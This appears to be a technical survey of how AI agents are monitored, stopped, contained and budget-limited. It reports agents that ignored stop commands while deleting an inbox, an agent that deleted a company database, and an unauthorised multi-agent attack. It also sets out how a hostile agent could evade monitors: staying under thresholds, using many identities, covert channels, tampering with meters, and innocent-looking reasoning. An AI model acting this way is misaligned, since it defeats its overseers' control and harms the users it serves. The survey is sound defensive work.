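Engineers often use a saga for long jobs that span several systems. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how a saga breaks the job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating operation, such as a refund for a payment. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating operations in reverse order.

Researchers have adapted this to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it constructs the workflow, while STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for using a language model to find the inputs for the compensating calls, because the model may invent them. For example, a refund sent to an invented account number would cause further damage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires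 an explicit compensation instruction alongside each action that has outside effects. It also warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted since.

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's own state, but restoring one doesn't undo anything outside the agent. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives an example in LangGraph, where submitting a payment and fetching its receipt are a single step, and the framework saves a checkpoint only after the whole step finishes. If the payment goes through and the receipt fails, the restored agent has an approval to pay and no record of having paid, so it pays again. *ACRFence* (2026) tested a similar failure, and all ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, compared with none of the ten without checkpoints. The checkpoint in these trials was just before the irreversible action, so they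 show how the failure happens but don't estimate how often it does.

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, with a separate instance for each run. By this assessment, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Most of the runs involved answering research questions, which seldom changes outside systems, so the share of recoverable runs could be lower for agents that handle money or accounts.

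### An agent that ignored "stop"

Every fallback needs a way to trigger it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the host runtime had to shorten the conversation history, and according to Yue, as quoted by Willison, this removed her instruction.

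The OpenClaw agent began deleting emails from Yue's inbox. A screenshot shows that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and ended the processes by hand. Krebs on Security (2026) gives a similar account.

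OpenClaw had a stop command outside the model. Commenters told Yue that the software would have recognised a plain "stop". Within days, OpenClaw released a version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which suggests that the earlier version had passed these phrases to the model as ordinary messages. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the host runtime now delivers ordinary messages by default after the current tool calls finish and before the next model query. If one of those calls is a script that deletes a thousand emails, a message sent while it runs arrives too late to stop the deletions, and the model may still ignore it.

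A longer list of stop phrases helps, but a frightened user may type something else. A stop button that the host runtime handles directly would not depend on wording. It should work from wherever the user is likely to be and stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users who want to end a background process to ask the agent to kill it, so stopping the process depends on the agent again. Since September, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, so the stop command also has to cancel the saved task.

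Revoking the agent's access at the email provider would work even if the agent's computer stopped responding. The provider is also the best place for an automatic limit. The screenshot shows the agent using shell commands, so a monitor that received only tool names would have recorded a series of shell calls. A gateway that counted deletions could have paused the agent after the first 20.

### Graduated containment

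Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, argue against abrupt termination. If a monitor kills a trading agent partway through a series of trades, for example, the firm may hold a risky position without the second trade that was meant to offset it. Their framework for supervising agents, developed at Barclays, has four levels of containment:

1. The agent continues under closer monitoring, and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
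2. The agent may complete its current task but can't make new plans until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses access to some tools or receives read-only versions.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment, where simulated tools return realistic responses without affecting anything.

MI9 reserves termination for critical violations that the other levels fail to contain. Restrictions on a parent agent can also extend to its subagents.

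The right starting level depends on the harm. Level 2 would have let Yue's agent finish deleting the inbox, because that was its current task by then. Level 4 needs a convincing simulation of every tool, and an agent that receives a simulated payment confirmation may wrongly tell a customer that the money is on its way.

Language models wrote the evaluation's 1,033 scenarios and the activity logs, and a language model judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. OpenTelemetry combined with a general policy engine detected 94.0% and blocked 11.6%. The difference between detecting and blocking matters most for irreversible actions. Wang, Singhal and colleagues did not measure whether the agents still completed their tasks, so the evaluation doesn't test the main claim for graduated containment, that it does less damage than termination. MI9 uses information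 about the agent's goals and plans, so it is not content-blind, although a content-blind monitor could trigger the same four levels.

### What agents do after a refusal

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, did measure task success. They ran two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one version the model acted freely. In another, it first made a plan, and a second instance of the model checked each action against the company's rules and sent rejected actions back for revision. The table compares the two versions:

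| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The checks hardly changed the number of completed tasks. The one sizeable drop, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, is within the variation between runs. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation, some of which went to planning.

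The checks also did little to improve safety. Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for the shop, where nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed still involved a violation. Most of those violations were invented customer or order numbers.

After a rejection, the agent completed the task in roughly 5–21% of cases. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents can't find a permitted alternative even when the checker identifies the problem. But most of the failures probably had other causes, because the models completed only 21.3% of tasks in episodes without any rejection or technical error, compared with 18.7% in episodes with rejections alone. Completion fell to 7.7% in episodes with both rejections and technical errors.

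These checkers read the text and could explain their objections. A content-blind monitor can report only which limit the agent reached, so the host runtime should add what the agent may still do, such as submit its unfinished work.

### One layer or three

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three residents. A check before the robot moves can establish whether the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. But checking whether a room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information about the building, and checking whether the robot is about to hit someone is possible only while it is moving.

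Each layer has its own response. The top one rejects or revises the plan, the middle one restricts it or hands control to a person, and the bottom one slows or stops the robot. The probability that the whole system is safe is the product

P(plan acceptable) × P(conditions acceptable, given the plan) × P(movement safe, given both).

If each factor is 99%, the product is about 97%, and perfecting one layer raises it only to 98%.

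The argument shows convincingly that safety depends on information from three stages. It is a weaker case for three separate components, because one program could make all three checks in turn. Bensalem and colleagues accept this but argue that such a program would hide the boundaries between the checks and make them harder to certify. They present no experiment and acknowledge that a layer could meet its guarantee by blocking everything.

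By this account, a content-blind monitor belongs mainly in the bottom layer, where it can limit how much an agent does and how fast. If it has a trustworthy label such as "production", it can also enforce part of the middle layer. It can't judge whether the plan is what the user wanted.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor may crash, lose its connection or receive records too late. A fail-closed system then blocks the agent, and a fail-open system lets it continue. MI9 fails open when events arrive too late to be put in order. Wang, Singhal and colleagues defend this by arguing that mistakenly halting legitimate work is often worse than missing an occasional violation. The experiments in *The Verifier Tax* also failed open, by accepting an agent's action after three rejections in a row. This happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures changed the completion rate by at most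 0.3 percentage points.

A rough calculation shows when failing open is cheaper than failing closed. Suppose a monitor is unavailable for 0.1% of 10,000 daily runs, stopping a legitimate run costs $40, and one run in 500 is a runaway. Failing closed stops ten runs a day, at a cost of $400. Failing open leaves those ten runs unprotected, and about once in 50 days one of them is a runaway. Failing closed for 50 days costs $20,000, so failing open is cheaper if an unprotected runaway costs less than that.

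This assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the agent's. A runaway loop can produce so many records that it overloads the monitor, which would then fail when the operator needs it. The operator can also choose between failing open and failing closed for each kind of action. File reads can fail open, but payments and deletions should fail closed. Failing closed is dangerous when the agent itself protects a system, for example by restarting failed servers, so a fixed script should be ready to take over from such an agent.

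### Resuming after a trip

After a temporary fault, it is enough to wait before letting the agent continue, as a circuit breaker does. In other cases, the operator or the host runtime has to find out what happened first. *Agent libOS* requires this for actions with an unknown outcome. In the invoice example, the host runtime would check whether the payment service has a payment with the saved key.

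If the operator restores a checkpoint, the host runtime should confirm that the checkpoint matches the current environment. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, compares recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes with the restored environment before letting the model act. A content-blind monitor can compare the hashes.

*ACRFence* requires that credentials an agent has used up remain used up after the agent is restored to an earlier state. Otherwise, one approval could authorise two payments, or someone could rewind the agent to the moment after an approval and direct it to use that approval for something else. The restore must also leave spending totals unchanged.

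Something about the task should change before a stopped agent resumes. An agent that tripped a loop detector because a file was missing will probably trip it again until somebody supplies the file.

### The pressure to loosen limits

Each false trip gives the operator a reason to raise a limit, and nobody complains that a limit is too high until something goes wrong. If a team raises a $10 cap by 20% after every false trip, the cap passes $60 after ten false trips. The same pressure would have led the fighter pilots to switch off their collision avoidance system after one false recovery.

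The way a team measures success can add to the damage. Wang, Singhal and colleagues tuned MI9 to minimise the combined operator time and false blocks from its interventions. A monitor that never intervenes would score best on this measure alone, so a team that uses it must also count missed violations.

Before raising a limit, an operator can replay old event records to see which genuine trips the new value would have missed. An exception for one type of task, with an expiry date, does less harm than a higher limit for every agent. A gentler fallback also gives the team less reason to raise the limit, because a false trip might then pause the agent for two minutes until someone approves more money, instead of destroying an afternoon's work.

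## What an adversary can do within the limits

Most of the agents described so far caused trouble without trying to defeat a monitor. An adversary who knows the limits can plan around them, so a monitor's record on past failures does not reliably predict what it will stop.

### Faulty, misled and hostile agents

A faulty agent does harm by mistake. It doesn't adapt to the monitor, so a loop detector that caught 90% of loops last month should catch about the same share next month if the model and the tasks stay the same.

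A misled agent tries to do its task, but an attacker controls some of its input, such as a web page or a tool's replies. The attacker can study the limits and adapt to them, but can influence the agent only through that input.

A hostile agent works against its operators. It chooses every action and can use all its permissions. It may have information about the monitor. It can also do its assigned task well while pursuing another aim.

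The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring can detect. Any of the three kinds of agent could take an unauthorised action, so an operator can seldom tell from event records which kind it is dealing with.

### Detectors and bounds

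A detector flags activity that looks abnormal, while a bound blocks activity beyond a fixed total. One threshold can serve as either. Suppose an operator limits an agent to 100 emails a day because no past run sent more than 60. The limit won't detect an agent that sends 99 unwanted emails, but it still stops the agent from sending more than 100, whatever the agent's purpose.

An adversary can try to make a bad run resemble a good one, which weakens any detector. A bound holds regardless of how the run looks, but it has to leave room for the busiest legitimate run, and a hostile agent can use all of that room. The operator should therefore set the bound at a loss they could tolerate. A detector can still reduce the typical loss by stopping careless attacks early.

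### A tool that runs up the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker tries to waste the victim's money. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested content-blind limits against such attacks on honest agents. The attacker controls a remote tool that the agent already has permission to use. The tool returns plausible but inflated results that encourage further work. Because the agent resends its history with every query, the victim pays for each result repeatedly.

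The team designed six variants. Some enlarged the input, some drew out long answers, some prolonged the run, and a few adapted during the run. Across 243 sessions with six families of models, including harmless sessions for comparison, the highest ratio of total input to the session's first query was 14,293, partly because the sessions began with very short requests. A harmless session with GPT-4o reached a ratio of 209. The 69 attacks for which the team had prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while none of nine harmless sessions cost more than $0.025.

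Deleting old results would remove the repeated charges, but agents often need those results. On tasks that required earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with each of two providers when the host runtime deleted them. When it replaced them with short summaries, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21–36% more than deleting or summarising them. Summarising is therefore a good defence, but the host runtime has to read the results to do it.

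The four limits need only counts and prices. Zhang and colleagues tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones were:

| Limit | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of input | 20,000 tokens per query and 50,000 per session |
| Growth of input | 10,000 tokens between queries, or three times the first query if the growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
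| Spending | $0.10 per session |

Of the four limits, the growth limit is a detector and the other three are bounds. The team replayed 41 recorded attacks that lasted more than one turn, and the limits stopped every one under all three settings. The team then removed the growth detector and tested six attacks, one of each kind. The bounds still contained all six, but the loss in five of them rose by a factor of 4 to 15, in one case from $0.022 to $0.151.

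A recorded attack can't adapt when it reaches a limit, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate thresholds. They designed six of these to stay below the growth detector's threshold. All seven were stopped, at a cost of no more than about $0.105 each against the $0.10 limit. One recorded attack that used several tools overshot by more under the same settings, costing $0.128 by the time the limits stopped it. Spending can exceed the limit because the monitor doesn't reserve any of the budget before a call.

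In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next query, and a provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

The growth detector tripped on 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. The runs covered 210 scenarios, each repeated with five models, and averaged about three turns, so they hardly test long jobs. Under the moderate settings, the limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 longer workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth turn. After the team changed this limit to apply only when the input was growing, it interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of limits still contained all 41 attacks. But the team had designed the change around those workflows, and the spending limit still stopped seven of them.

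To reduce such false trips, Zhang and colleagues tried a spending limit that rises with progress. It starts at $0.10, rises to $0.13 after the host runtime has verified seven of ten milestones, and reaches $0.16 after all ten. The agent's own reports of progress don't count. Agents with this limit succeeded on 22 of 24 long tasks. Under a fixed limit of $0.10, they succeeded on 13, and the limit stopped nine tasks early. Average cost rose from $0.099 under the fixed limit to $0.113 under the rising one.

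This comparison used one small model with the other three limits switched off, and the order of the runs affected the result. With the fixed limit, 4 of 12 runs succeeded when it was tested first and 9 of 12 when it was tested second, perhaps because cached text made the later runs cheaper. A fixed limit of $0.16 should also have let the 22 successful runs finish, because they all stayed under the progress-based limit, which never rose above $0.16. The advantage of the progress-based limit is that it still stops a run that makes no progress at about $0.10.

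Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public repositories of software that connects tools to agents. Only 71 contained code for any of the four kinds of limit, and none had all four. Much of this software runs on the tool's side, so the search doesn't show how many host runtimes have such limits.

These results do not establish how well the limits would contain a hostile agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that every adaptive attack must eventually use up input, growth, calls or money. This is true of an attacker trying to run up costs, because each success raises a number that the monitor measures. A hostile agent may have an aim that requires very little of any of these, such as deleting a backup. It could also choose among all its tools, start other programs or look for other access keys, whereas the attacker in this study controlled only what a tool returned.

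### Staying below the thresholds

The simplest way for an agent to evade the monitor is to stay below its alert thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret helps only until the agent has tripped a few of them. Random review is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on how a run looks. If people check a random 5% of all runs, an agent that misbehaves in 50 runs has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that nobody checks any of those 50. The reviewers must still recognise the misbehaviour when they read it.

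An adversary can also spread activity over time. A limit of $5 a day allows $1,825 a year. The operator can keep the daily limit to slow losses and add a yearly limit of, for example, $300 to cap the total. The monitor then has to keep its totals for a year, through restarts and upgrades.

An adversary can defeat a per-identity limit by spreading activity over many identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to control identities, one participant in a network can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. The operator of a group of agents can be that authority by having the host runtime issue every identity and count its activity against a limit for the task or person behind it. Adding agents then doesn't raise the total activity allowed. A public service that gives each new account a free allowance has less control, because it usually can't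 tell whether a hundred accounts belong to one person.

### One permitted action

Counting actions doesn't help when the first one does the damage. The agent at PocketOS needed one command to delete the company's database, and a hostile agent could do the same on purpose. As shown earlier, a monitor can't tell a harmful action from a harmless one if both leave the same records.

The defence is to restrict the action itself. The operator can withdraw the permission, require a person's approval, or delay the effect so that someone can cancel it. A service can also limit the size of each action. If a refund tool refuses any payment above $50 and the monitor allows 20 refunds a day, an agent can pay out at most $1,000 a day in false refunds. In general,

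total harm ≤ number of actions × greatest harm from one action,

provided that the harm from separate actions simply adds up. A shell tool has no useful maximum for the second factor, because one command can erase everything the agent has access to.

### Signals in permitted behaviour

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the program has no access to the customer's other files, it might pass the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem, and divided the possible leaks into three categories:

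- **Storage:** the program writes the data somewhere that its owner can read.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides the data in something its owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels:** the program uses something that nobody designed for communication, such as its effect on the computer's speed.

The bill is a useful example because it consists of the same kind of numbers that a content-blind monitor watches. Every number can be within its limit and still carry a message. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more.

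In Lampson's remedy, called masking, the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program can only accept or refuse the job. For a covert channel, the operating system must make the program's visible behaviour match a pattern the customer has specified, slowing the program down if necessary. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

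Suppose an outsider can observe only how many requests an agent makes each hour, from 0 to 100. A choice among n distinguishable values conveys at most log₂ n bits, so the count conveys at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, an hour. Leaking a 128-bit secret would take at least 20 hours. If the host runtime adds dummy requests to bring every hour's total to 50 or 100, the limit falls to one bit an hour, and leaking the secret would take at least 128 hours. If every hour has exactly 100 requests, the count conveys no information.

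A content-blind monitor can't distinguish a signal hidden in the pattern of requests from ordinary variation, but it can enforce a fixed pattern, because it needs only counts and times to do so. A fixed pattern costs money and delays urgent work. If outsiders can observe the size and exact timing of each request, the operator must fix those too. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so data may still escape after the known channels are limited.

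### Interference with the meter

A limit is useless if the agent can lower the recorded total. The operator should keep the meter out of the agent's reach and compare the meter's totals with a second source that uses different credentials and logs, so that one break-in can't compromise both.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face between 8 and 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI did not discover it until a week later. According to the article, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another.

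An adversary might also exploit network faults that make the monitor's totals wrong. Suppose the monitor reserves $5 for a call, receives no reply within a minute, and returns the $5 to the budget. If the call then finishes after the agent has spent the returned $5, the agent has spent $10 from a $5 budget.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a defence against this error. Each unit of budget is a credit that has only one owner at a time. Before sending a request, the system saves a signed permit and sets the credit aside, and a gateway accepts the request only after checking the permit. The paper proves that budgets hold despite lost replies, repeated messages and broken connections. The proof assumes, among other things, that requests can't bypass the gateway, that records survive crashes and that the system can authenticate its participants.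 In tests, the paper's checking tools detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout.

### Provoked trips

An attacker who can't get past a limit may be able to use it to block legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hostile tool can exhaust a session's budget before the agent finishes its task. The limit then prevents a larger bill, but it also stops the agent from finishing.

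Separate allowances reduce this damage. If ten agents share $100 and a hostile tool makes one of them spend it all, the other nine stop too. If each agent has its own $10, the same attack uses up $10 and stops one agent. A spending limit on each tool reduces the damage further, because an agent that reaches the limit on one tool can continue with the others.

When an attacker deliberately trips the monitor, records of which tool used up the budget help the operator respond. Removing that tool ends the attack, while raising the limit gives the attacker more money to waste. If the monitor pauses the agent instead of killing it, the agent can finish its work once the tool is removed.

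### The loss that remains possible

Suppose K identities hold budgets. Identity i has a cap Cᵢ and can overshoot it by at most oᵢ. Its measured spending can't exceed Cᵢ + oᵢ, so the total loss L satisfies

L ≤ (C₁ + o₁) + (C₂ + o₂) + … + (C_K + o_K).

If K identities each have a cap of C, the measured loss is at most K × C plus the total overshoot. For example, suppose 50 agents each have a $10 cap, make one call at a time, and pay at most $0.50 per call. If the monitor checks the total after each call, they can spend at most $500 plus $25 of overshoot. If they share one $100 budget, K is 1 and they can spend at most $125, or $100 if the monitor reserves each call's maximum price before allowing it.

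This bound applies equally to faulty, misled and hostile agents, but it has several conditions:

- Every action that costs money passes through the meter.
- The meter never records less than the true cost.
- Agents can't create identities with new budgets or raise their own caps.
- Restarting an agent doesn't reset its total.
- The number of simultaneous calls and the price of each have known maximums.

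If the caps renew daily, the bound applies to each day separately. A hostile agent will try to break one of the conditions the bound depends on, so an operator should test them as carefully as the monitor's code.

Subagents don't increase K if they receive only a share of their parent's money. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this holds however often the agents retry, because every retry draws on the same pool. Its method also checks the planned division of the budget before the first model query. The proof assumes that no agent exceeds its own budget, so K must include the overshoot if a monitor checks only after each call.

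The bound covers only what the meter measures. A $10 cap on model queries doesn't limit the value of the files an agent deletes or the secrets it publishes. An operator can add separate caps on deletions and messages, but a single deletion or message may still be very harmful.

### Adding a monitor that reads content

A monitor that reads content can catch some attacks that counting misses. It can recognise a command that deletes a backup or an email that contains a password, even if the agent does this only once. Zavrak's detector found altered tool calls much more reliably with the text than without it.

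The main weakness of a monitor that reads content is that the agent writes part of what the monitor reads, including commands, reports and reasoning. A hostile agent may be able to do the same harm and describe it more innocently. If a content-blind meter is sound, the agent can lower the reading only by doing less.

The danger is greatest when a monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when that reasoning is the main clue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It bases this on how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what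 they write. OpenAI calls both imperfect measures of whether a monitor would catch a model.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report for AISI that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), AISI found that in 45% of its attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox, excluding refusals, a recent model evaded a monitor that was given only its actions; the rate for earlier models was under 15%.

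Published accuracy figures may not predict how well a content-reading monitor would work against a hostile agent. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

A content-reading monitor may also share faults with the agent. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that these monitors are often built from the developers' own models. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, a text that misleads one may well mislead the other. A meter doesn't share that weakness, but it and the monitor could still fail together if both received the same false records.

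These weaknesses are a reason to use the two kinds of monitor together, since a counter can make a fallible content-reading monitor more effective. Suppose a content-reading monitor has a 23% chance of missing each harmful attempt, independently of the others. If it blocks the attempts it catches but lets the agent continue, an agent that tries ten times has a 93% chance (1 − 0.77¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the counter halts the agent at the first blocked attempt, that chance falls to 23%, because the agent succeeds only if the monitor misses its first attempt. If the counter halts the agent at the third blocked attempt, the chance is 54%.

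The stricter rule also stops more legitimate runs, and hostile agents are presumably rare, so the operator may prefer to pause the agent for review. The spending cap should apply regardless of the content-reading monitor's output. If that monitor can approve extra spending, an agent that misleads it can raise its own limit.
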